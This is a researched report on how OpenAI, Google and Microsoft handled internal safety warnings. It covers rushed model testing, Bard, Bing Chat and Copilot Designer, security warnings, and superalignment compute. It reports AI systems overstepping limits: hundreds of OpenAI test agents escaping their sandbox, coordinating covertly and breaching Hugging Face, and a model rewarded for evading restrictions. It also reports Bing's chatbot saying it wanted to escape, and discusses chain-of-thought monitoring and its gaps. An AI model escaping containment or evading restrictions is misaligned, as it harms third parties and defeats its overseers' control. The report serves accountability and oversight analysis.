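Commercial pressure soon returned. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Two months later The Wall Street Journal described how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on the answers people preferred in millions of head-to-head comparisons a day. According to the passages quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct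 OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, Altman had referred to such user signals in a recent memo. OpenAI can use these signals safely if its other tests are good enough, but the same sort of data had outweighed the testers in April.

### Shorter tests for later models

The preparedness team wanted GPT-4o's rushed testing to be an exception, and OpenAI's spokesperson said the company would allow more time in future. Four months later OpenAI launched o1, a model designed to reason through problems before answering. Kahn and colleagues reported that many teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, and that leaders overruled them. Altman reportedly wanted to show investors in the company's latest funding round that OpenAI was still ahead. Some objections concerned safety and others the model's inconsistent performance, so only part of this dispute counts as overriding a safety objection.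 Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, defended the launch and said OpenAI had tested o1 rigorously. No serious harm has been publicly traced to o1's early release.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. Its article, which Goldbach (2025) copied in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. Some testers of o3, the successor to o1, had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had six months. One person testing o3 called the haste "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". When OpenAI released o3, METR wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time.

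The sources had two more complaints. OpenAI had promised to train versions of its models for dangerous tasks, such as making a virus more transmissible, to see how much harm a determined user could do with them. It had done this only to a limited extent, and with an older, weaker model. It had also run some safety tests on near-final versions instead of the models it released.

OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster, that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks, and that the near-final versions were "basically identical" to the released ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could save a lot of time on tests that OpenAI already knows how to run, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought to look for. One GPT-4 tester said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only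 two months into testing. Within days of the article, OpenAI published a new version of the Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new version no longer required tests of specially trained models. He wrote on X, as quoted by Fortune, that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad the company had updated the framework, since it wasn't strictly required to. OpenAI did run such a test on its open-weight model that summer.

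The Financial Times' sources objected strongly to the shrinking schedules, but the article does not identify which executives heard their objections or how they answered, so it doesn't prove that leaders overrode them. The sources feared that someone would turn a poorly tested model into a weapon, but no catastrophe of that kind has been publicly traced to o3. In the *Madison Askins Complaint* (2026), filed over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI reduced its safety testing in the months before the attack and that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. The timing fits the newspaper's report, but it doesn't establish that longer tests would have changed ChatGPT's answers.

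The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Before the Hugging Face breach, executives reportedly put shipping dates ahead of two employees' emailed warnings about unmonitored tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August, after the breach, OpenAI delayed Astra because it feared hackers could use the model to overwhelm human defenders. The delay shows that OpenAI could still move a launch date when the danger was obvious. No public figures for 2026 show whether testers now routinely get weeks or only days.

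### Google's launch of Bard

A year before GPT-4o, Google had faced similar pressure to launch, from OpenAI and Microsoft. ChatGPT's success alarmed Google's leaders, and Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February 2023. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March.

Google had asked employees to try Bard before its launch, and many were appalled. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that one tester called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could get people seriously hurt or killed. In February, an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

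*In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, The New York Times, 2023) reported that two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group recommended blocking Bard's release because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to two people familiar with the process, the group's director, Jen Gennai, removed that recommendation from their document and played down the risks.

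Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether it should go ahead. She also said that she had corrected their mistaken assumptions and added further risks. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said that it had limited the release because of these internal debates.

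If Gennai's account is right, the senior leaders weighed the risks and accepted them, and the limits on the launch may have been a small concession. If the two anonymous sources are right, the people who approved Bard may never have seen that its reviewers wanted to stop it. In that case, Gennai overrode the objection herself, and her superiors based their decision on an edited version of the evidence. They almost certainly knew that staff were unhappy, but a message on an internal forum is easier to dismiss than a formal recommendation from the company's own reviewers. Google could settle most of this by publishing both versions of the document, but it has not done so.

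The employees were right that Bard would give people false information. In April 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, prompted it to produce 100 false narratives on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, and got misinformation without any caveat for 78 of them. Later that year Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, admitted that he had used Bard for legal research and passed on citations to nonexistent court cases, which his own lawyer then put in a court filing. The employees' worst predictions were of plane crashes and diving deaths, and no one has publicly traced either to Bard's advice.

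## Microsoft's handling of warnings about Bing Chat and Copilot Designer

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to users six weeks before Google released Bard, and it too had received warnings beforehand. One came from OpenAI, whose model the chatbot used. Ten months after the Bing chatbot's launch, a Microsoft engineer began warning about Copilot Designer, an image generator already in public use.

### Warnings before Bing Chat

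Microsoft's ethics staff raised the earliest known concerns. In its investigation into Google's dispute over Bard, The New York Times reported that ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had written several documents about a planned chatbot in 2022. They feared that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken people's critical thinking and erode the facts society relies on. A few more weeks of testing would not have settled these fears, because they concerned chatbots' effects on the public over years. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway and closed its ethics and society team a month later.

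A much more specific warning came next from India, where Microsoft was testing a search chatbot code-named Sydney. Fortune (2023) reported that a user there posted some of its hostile replies online on 23 November 2022. Semafor found that early testers had complained on Microsoft's own forum. These posts came from customers, so they were not internal safety objections, and it is unclear whether any executive saw them. However, The Decoder reported that Microsoft knew the chatbot was a little weird at launch.

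OpenAI warned Microsoft early in 2023. In June, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down. HKCERT quotes the Journal as saying the warning concerned "the perils of rushing to integrate OpenAI's technology without training it more". According to Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early*, OpenAI thought odd exchanges were likely because Bing was using an unfinished version of GPT-4.

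The advice made technical sense. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, including quarrels and melodrama. Developers then train it on examples and human ratings to stay helpful and calm. If a company cuts this second stage short, the model will probably produce some argumentative replies.

Some people inside Microsoft also wanted to wait, but for commercial reasons. Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push* describes staff who worried that ChatGPT would overshadow Bing and wanted to learn from how customers used it before coming to market.

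### The launch and the five-turn limit

Microsoft unveiled the new Bing on 7 February 2023, a day after Google announced Bard, and at first gave access to only a limited number of users. By 14 February, some of them were calling the chatbot unhinged and argumentative (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*). A GeekWire reporter found that it kept making basic mistakes and denying them.

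Two days later Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, published the conversation that made the chatbot notorious. It wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it loved Roose, and it insisted that he was unhappily married.

The day after Roose's column appeared, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each made up of one question and its answer. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes the limit as a way to keep the chatbot from behaving erratically. The limit works because a chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so a few strange or hostile replies make more of them likely. Starting a new conversation removes that text. The limit did not change the model itself, although OpenAI had recommended training it more. Microsoft later relaxed the limit.

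Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the company could not have discovered such behavior in a laboratory. He was probably right that testers would have missed it, since few would spend two hours asking a chatbot about its hidden desires. But Microsoft had already tried a chatbot on real users in India, who had complained about hostile replies 11 weeks before the launch.

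### Which model did Microsoft test in India?

Those complaints should have worried Microsoft more if the Indian users were talking to GPT-4, because they would then have been evidence of the problem in the model it was about to launch. With an older model, executives could reasonably have hoped that GPT-4 would behave better. Microsoft's account of which model the users were talking to has changed several times.

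In February 2023, Microsoft told reporters that the chat feature in India had used "earlier models". It first said the testing dated back more than a year, according to Al-Sibai in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, and then told Semafor that testing had begun in late 2020. Even if both statements are true, they don't establish which model was running in November 2022, because Microsoft could have switched to a newer one during the test.

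Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, challenged this account in June 2024. In a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald, he said that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian test had included a then-unreleased version of GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft began the test without approval from the two companies' Deployment Safety Board. He added that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behavior and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

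Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. It is unclear what this predecessor was, since Microsoft has said the joint board's procedures dated from 2021.

Most of the later evidence contradicts Shaw:

- Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a safety team at OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it.
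- The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that an OpenAI employee had taken a director, Tasha McCauley, aside after a board meeting to ask whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings, according to the passage quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".
- Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* states that OpenAI had advised against the test. It also reports that Microsoft, after the New Yorker article, confirmed having tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

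If Madhyamam, a regional Indian outlet, is right about the confirmation, the dispute over the model is settled and Shaw's denial was false. He may have been misinformed, since the test was two years old by then and Microsoft is a very large company.

Although Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, she objected because she wanted both companies to get used to following their safety procedures before the technology became more powerful. By that reasoning, her objection holds even though the test was harmless and the joint board could probably have approved it.

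Shaw's statement that a joint body approved the February launch, however, may well be correct. If so, OpenAI was urging Microsoft to slow down while a board that included OpenAI's own people let the launch proceed. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because the board's reviews depend on how capable a model is, and a chatbot that insults people may be unfit to release without being capable enough to alarm the board.

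### Shane Jones's warnings about Copilot Designer

Copilot Designer launched in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator and later used DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024). Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested the model as a personal project. In early December 2023, he found a flaw that let him bypass some of its safeguards and reported it to Microsoft. The company told him to report it to OpenAI himself, which he did.

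Jones described what followed in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, with his earlier letters attached. On 14 December, when he says the flaw was still unfixed, he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's directors to suspend DALL·E 3. He promptly told his superiors, partly because Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete the post immediately, and that an explanation would follow by email. Jones deleted it. He says he asked repeatedly for the explanation over the next month and that the lawyers never replied. He did not know whether Microsoft ever passed his letter to OpenAI's directors.

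Microsoft may have had an ordinary reason to object to Jones's post. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publicize it, and Jones had waited two weeks. But his post didn't explain how to exploit the flaw, so deleting it did little to protect users, though it did stop an employee from repeating a warning in public.

On 30 January 2024, Jones wrote to Washington state's two US senators, its attorney general and a congressman. Days earlier, 404 Media had reported on sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift, allegedly made by a group that shared ways to bypass the safeguards of tools such as Microsoft Designer. Jones wrote that he had warned of this kind of abuse, though he did not show that the group had used the flaw he found.

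OpenAI told reporters that it had investigated Jones's report immediately and that the technique he described did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said the technique did not bypass the filters in its own image products either. It also said it had "robust internal reporting channels to properly investigate and remediate any issues" and had advised Jones to use them.

Jones had used Microsoft's internal channels for reporting AI concerns and found them "confusing, inconsistent, and immature". Reports to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI went to an email address that reached five employees. Senders got no tracking number or promised reply date. A senior leader on Copilot Designer told Jones that the office did not forward complaints about the product to his team. Jones contrasted this with Microsoft's system for handling cybersecurity reports, which he considered among the best in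 the world.

A broken reporting channel could explain why the product team missed Jones's early reports, but not its later inaction, because Jones met the senior managers responsible for the product and, on 14 February, posted his complaints on an internal forum for reaching senior leaders. The post got more than 70,000 views. He quoted chief executive Satya Nadella's words, "we have to act", and called for Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer temporarily.

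### What the image generator produced

By March Jones had collected more than 200 troubling images. The most serious came from innocent requests. When he typed only "car accident", the tool sometimes added a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car. He had not asked for anything sexual, so the usual defense of user misuse did not apply. OpenAI's October 2023 system card for DALL·E 3 had disclosed a similar tendency in an early version of the model, so both companies knew of the problem before Jones did.

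The prompt "pro choice" also produced what Jones called alarming pictures, and Windows Central mentions demons about to eat an infant among the images he generated. Copilot Designer also produced images of teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles when asked. Jones listed further problems with political bias, underage drinking and drug use, conspiracy theories, religion and the misuse of trademarks. Some of these are matters of taste or law as much as safety. He also credited the product team, writing that the tool was fairly good at catching widespread gun violence and blood.

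On 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to the board committee. He asked the committee for independent investigations into the lawyers' demand, the decision to keep marketing products with known risks, and the reporting system. He told the FTC that Microsoft had refused to withdraw the tool until it was safer. He had then suggested two smaller changes, a warning in the product and an age rating of 17 and over on the Android app, which Microsoft rated suitable for everyone. By his account, Microsoft made neither change. It had recently advertised Copilot with the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." during the Super Bowl.

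### Did Microsoft respond to the warnings or the publicity?

CNBC published Jones's complaints the day he sent the letters, and it generated similar images itself. Two days later it found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts in its article, including "pro choice", "four twenty" and the request for teenagers with assault rifles. Microsoft had also blocked "pro life". But "car accident" still produced gore, and "automobile accident" produced women in revealing clothes on top of wrecked cars.

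Microsoft even blocked the misspelling "pro choce", which CNBC had mentioned. That is hard to explain unless someone was working from the article. Jones had reported the images of teenagers with guns weeks earlier, but that prompt kept working until the press coverage. Microsoft said it was continuously adjusting its filters, and a deeper repair would take longer than adding words to a list. Still, the quick changes dealt with the examples readers could try themselves and mostly did not fix the underlying fault, which was that innocent requests could produce sexual content.

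The evidence that publicity prompted Microsoft to act is weaker for Bing Chat. On 15 February, the evening before Roose's column, Microsoft had already written that long conversations could push the chatbot into an unintended tone. It had learned this from users and might have limited conversation length without the bad publicity, though perhaps not as quickly. OpenAI's warning had at most a small influence on that change, since Microsoft neither postponed the launch nor held the chatbot back for more training.

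Neither OpenAI nor Jones got the main thing they asked for, though OpenAI was much better placed to persuade Microsoft. It had built the model, knew its weaknesses and could speak to Microsoft's executives as a partner before they had publicly committed themselves. Jones was one engineer among more than 200,000 employees, and he was asking Microsoft to withdraw a product that people already used.

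Competition explains the Bing decision well, because waiting would have given Google time to catch up. It explains less about Copilot Designer. Withdrawing the tool would have helped competitors, but Google accepted that disadvantage in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after offensive results made headlines. A warning label and a higher age rating would have hurt Microsoft far less than withdrawing the tool. Its leaders may have feared that either step would amount to admitting the product was unsafe for children.

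Jones still worked at Microsoft when he wrote the March letters, three months after his first report. He had met Senate staff in February, and the FTC confirmed receiving his letter but declined to comment further, according to Fortune (2024). It is unclear whether the agency or Microsoft's board ever investigated his complaints. Microsoft kept its image generator open to the public and in 2025 added its own model alongside OpenAI's.

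## Security warnings at OpenAI before the 2026 agent breaches

OpenAI's staff had warned about the company's internal security for years, but the fullest accounts appeared only in autumn 2026, after the company's own AI agents had shown how weak its defenses were. Outsiders can rarely check such warnings, whereas anyone could check some of Shane Jones's complaints about Copilot Designer by typing the same prompts. Employees also can't describe a security weakness in public without helping attackers.

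### Warnings since before ChatGPT

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, and charged him with planting it. Several former employees were not surprised, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne.

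Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, including to top leaders and the board. Staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. One of the best-known warnings to the board was a memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed.

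Their main concern was how much any one employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the company's research documentation was also on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, its internal chat. Reuters also reported a lack of regular security reviews, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the investigation, also lists internal tools as a concern.

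A monorepo is convenient for engineers, and many technology companies use one. OpenAI's was so large and complicated that it may once have deterred intruders. AI agents can now search a repository that size quickly, so the weakness became more dangerous as OpenAI and its rivals improved their products.

OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organizations and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and governments. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. OpenAI and one of the five sources said the company had also restricted access to sensitive research. A spokesperson said recent actions showed the security program "doing its job".

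The arrest partly supports this, since somebody found the device. But according to a court filing, the engineer had also looked up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia using an AI tool meant for employees. Staff had been complaining about this kind of broad internal access.

By late September, before the arrest, outside researchers had shown that people outside OpenAI could reach the monorepo. The security startup Hacktron got from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to the monorepo in less than 72 hours, according to Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*. The researchers made one harmless request to change the code and stopped without reading it, so they did not show how much a thief would have learned.

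OpenAI has begun to change its approach to security. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, has taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. In August 2026 he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, one source told Reuters. On 2 November, the day before Reuters published its investigation, OpenAI announced a security sprint with outside researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

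Moving that many engineers is expensive, and Sottiaux has the authority to slow product work for the sake of security. But he moved them the month after the Hugging Face breach and about four years after the first warnings, so the breach is a much more likely cause than the warnings.

It is less clear whether leaders overrode the earlier warnings. The five sources described what some employees concluded from their conversations with leaders, not what the leaders said. OpenAI may have fixed some weaknesses and postponed other repairs, as any company with a limited security budget does. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, gave a harsher explanation, writing on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. That fits the sources' accounts, though he was writing about the industry in general.

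### The emails about monitoring

The evidence is better for a warning that two employees emailed to top executives months before the breach. They wrote that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported the warning on 29 September, and its reporters had seen the emails.

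Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Business Standard's copy of the article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reports that, according to the two employees, OpenAI added no security protocols.

By the employees' account, the executives clearly overrode the warning. It came before the decision and reached people with the power to act, but it changed nothing. The headline's word "ignored" is slightly inaccurate because the executives did reply, though they addressed only the schedule. When testers asked for more time with GPT-4o in 2024, leaders at least had an older version ready to launch if the tests went badly. There is no sign of a similar fallback in this case.

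The article may not describe the whole exchange. The executives might have thought the test environment was secure enough without extra monitoring, and they might have said so elsewhere. OpenAI's response, as summarized with the article, was that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The claim about acting promptly seems to address another complaint in the article. Independent researchers had found bugs that exposed employees' internal communications and could have exposed users' chats, and they said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI's response doesn't explain why executives turned down the request for monitoring.

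### What OpenAI noticed before the breach

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and took part in an attack on Hugging Face without being told to. The table shows what staff noticed and how they responded, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
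|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
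| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face, then disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July |

OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Sabin (2026) concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

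None of these signals is known to have led to a safety objection. The team that saw the message board in May may have asked someone to stop the agents, but OpenAI's report doesn't mention it. On 27 June, on-call staff made the decision, and the agents' activity continued for another week until it caused the outage. OpenAI also wrote that, in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand that the agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered. If so, they didn't override anyone on this point, because the information hadn't reached them in a form they understood.

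The executives who received the emails still bear some responsibility for that. They had been told that monitoring was inadequate, and poor monitoring makes leaders more likely to miss a danger. Their insistence on speed may also have made on-call staff reluctant to interrupt a test, though there is no direct evidence of this.

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI, and the outside investigation had a narrower purpose. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the records they examined dated from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and the earlier incidents in training.

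Wijk and colleagues give independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments, and they found the company forthcoming. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern had influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

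### Would better monitoring have prevented the breach?

The exact measures the two employees wanted are not public, but OpenAI already had a suitable tool. It had long monitored the chain of thought of some of its models, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated this monitoring on agents doing internal coding rather than on research work such as the tests. Extending it would have taken computing power and time, but no new technology.

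OpenAI has since claimed that its new monitors would have caught the agents. In its August report, the company said they would have given more than a day's warning before the breach. According to Constantin, the company reported on 29 October that the monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay, which runs a monitor on saved records as if the events were happening live.

Thirty hours' warning would have been enough to protect Hugging Face if someone had stopped the test promptly, but it might not have protected everyone else. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came early on 11 July. If OpenAI counted the 30 hours back from that leak, the alarm would have sounded late on 9 July. By then the agents had been reaching the internet for almost two days and had broken into an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal.

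The replay is good evidence that the agents' records contained signs of trouble that a monitor could recognize in time. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened in July, for three reasons.

The replay benefited from hindsight. OpenAI had studied the attack for three months before it announced the replay, so it knew what its monitors needed to find, whereas the employees' monitors would have had to recognize behavior that hardly anyone expected.

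A replay of one attack also doesn't show how often the monitor raises false alarms. The July experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000 agents, a batch of 20,000 would produce 20 false alarms, and tired staff might dismiss a real alarm that came with them.

The most serious limitation of a replay is that it tests the monitor but not the people who receive its warnings. On 27 June an alarm went off and responders correctly traced it to the agents, but the test continued. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing work after a serious alarm addresses this failure to act. If the two employees had won better monitoring without such a rule, OpenAI might only have had more warnings that nobody acted on.

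But the replay probably understates what they could have achieved, because it can't measure the benefit of correcting the model's behavior before the attack. OpenAI found that the model mainly responsible had learned some of its bad habits in training, where it was sometimes rewarded for getting around restrictions. Agents were already misusing OpenAI's systems in May, so if the company had expanded its monitoring when the employees asked, it might have corrected this behavior before the July test began.

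Better monitoring would probably have prevented the breach of Hugging Face if OpenAI had also told staff to stop a test when in doubt, but monitoring alone might well have failed.

### The warnings in court and in Congress

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His case depends heavily on what the company knew before the attack. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

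The employees' emails could help the state more than the signs of escape that Smalley describes. On OpenAI's account, the alert of 27 June shows only what on-call staff knew. The emails show that top executives knew of the monitoring problem months earlier and gave the release date as their reason for continuing. This makes it harder to argue that the danger surprised OpenAI's leaders, though it doesn't prove that anyone foresaw an attack on another company.

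The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the investigation. OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents. California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but the court could count violations differently. The state also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, described in Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), and these could matter much more than the penalties.

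OpenAI responded that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, including publishing its technical report and commissioning the independent one. It also said the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have said that their models broke into real systems during tests. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was uniquely careless, but it does not answer the charge that the company disregarded warnings about its own tests.

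In their October letter to Altman, House Democrats cited the two employees' emailed warnings and asked about them, as well as about the dismissal of three safety researchers. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the group, had written to OpenAI about the breach that summer. According to Constantin, the lawmakers complained that the company's reply of 31 August had not mentioned the warnings. OpenAI may not have considered them relevant to Casar's questions, or the people who drafted the reply may not have known about them. The October letter contained 11 sets of questions, which the lawmakers asked OpenAI to answer by 13 November.

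## The dispute over the superalignment team's computing power

OpenAI founded its superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It chose Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to lead the team, and publicly promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power. Ten months later both men had resigned, and people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to that amount.

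Leaders can withhold resources from a team while leaving its mandate in place. Outsiders find this harder to spot than an overridden launch warning, because it happens over a series of budget meetings. It is also harder to judge, because every research team wants more chips than it gets, and a refusal may only mean that someone else had a better use for them. A request for chips becomes a safety objection when the team warns that necessary safety research won't happen without them. In this case, outsiders can compare the refusals with OpenAI's own pledge.

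### Why the team needed so many chips

AI companies had mostly been teaching their models to behave by having people rate the models' answers. That stops working once the answers are too complicated for people to judge. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, checking that it could be trusted, and then running it on a huge scale to work out how to control even smarter systems.

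In an interview on episode 24 of a podcast about AI risk (Filan, 2023), Leike called this strategy turning "compute into alignment". The team had about 20 people, and he doubted that it would exceed 100 within four years because he expected software to eventually do most of the work.

The earlier stages of the research also needed computing power. The team wanted AI assistants to find mistakes in another model's work, so that a person would only have to confirm them. More computing power would make the assistants better at this. The team also wanted software to examine the inside of a model automatically, which takes far more computing power for the company's largest model than for a small one. It planned to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods would detect them.

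The superalignment team needed to know whether its methods would keep working as models became more capable. It could study small models with few chips, but those studies couldn't answer that question. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, quotes a source as saying that the shortage of computing power prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

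Giving up chips was expensive for OpenAI. Its finance chief called computing power "the scarcest resource in AI" in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), and wrote that more of it would have brought in customers and revenue faster. By her figures, OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023 and annualized revenue of $2 billion. At that ratio, a fifth of the capacity corresponds to $400 million a year. This estimate is crude because OpenAI used many of its chips for research rather than to serve customers, but it suggests why executives might have regretted the pledge.

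### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI pledged to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for work on superintelligence alignment over a period of four years.

Leike told Filan that "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. The pledge therefore covered a large amount that would not grow as the company bought more. Leike would not say whether OpenAI would keep the share at 20% as its capacity grew. He thought the team might need much less than the pledge or much more, and he was optimistic that it could get more if it had a good use for it.

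The pledge had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the total coming in the fourth year.

It was also unclear who would get the computing power. OpenAI announced the new team and promised the 20% "to this effort" in the same sentence, which most readers would take to mean that the team would get it. Further down, however, the company called the team its main research bet but said it expected "many teams to contribute". Leike likewise told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in August 2023 that the computing power was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He explained that if his researchers invented a promising method, a team better at running things on a large scale might use much of the allocation. His remark helps OpenAI's case because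 he made it long before any public dispute.

### The refused requests

About half a dozen people familiar with the superalignment team told Kahn that OpenAI never came close to giving it 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023. The team instead got a much smaller share of the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between budget meetings. The sources said senior executives routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

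Leike had made the complaint under his own name a few days earlier. On 17 May 2024, the day after his last day at the company, he wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute", according to CNN (2024). He also wrote that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models.

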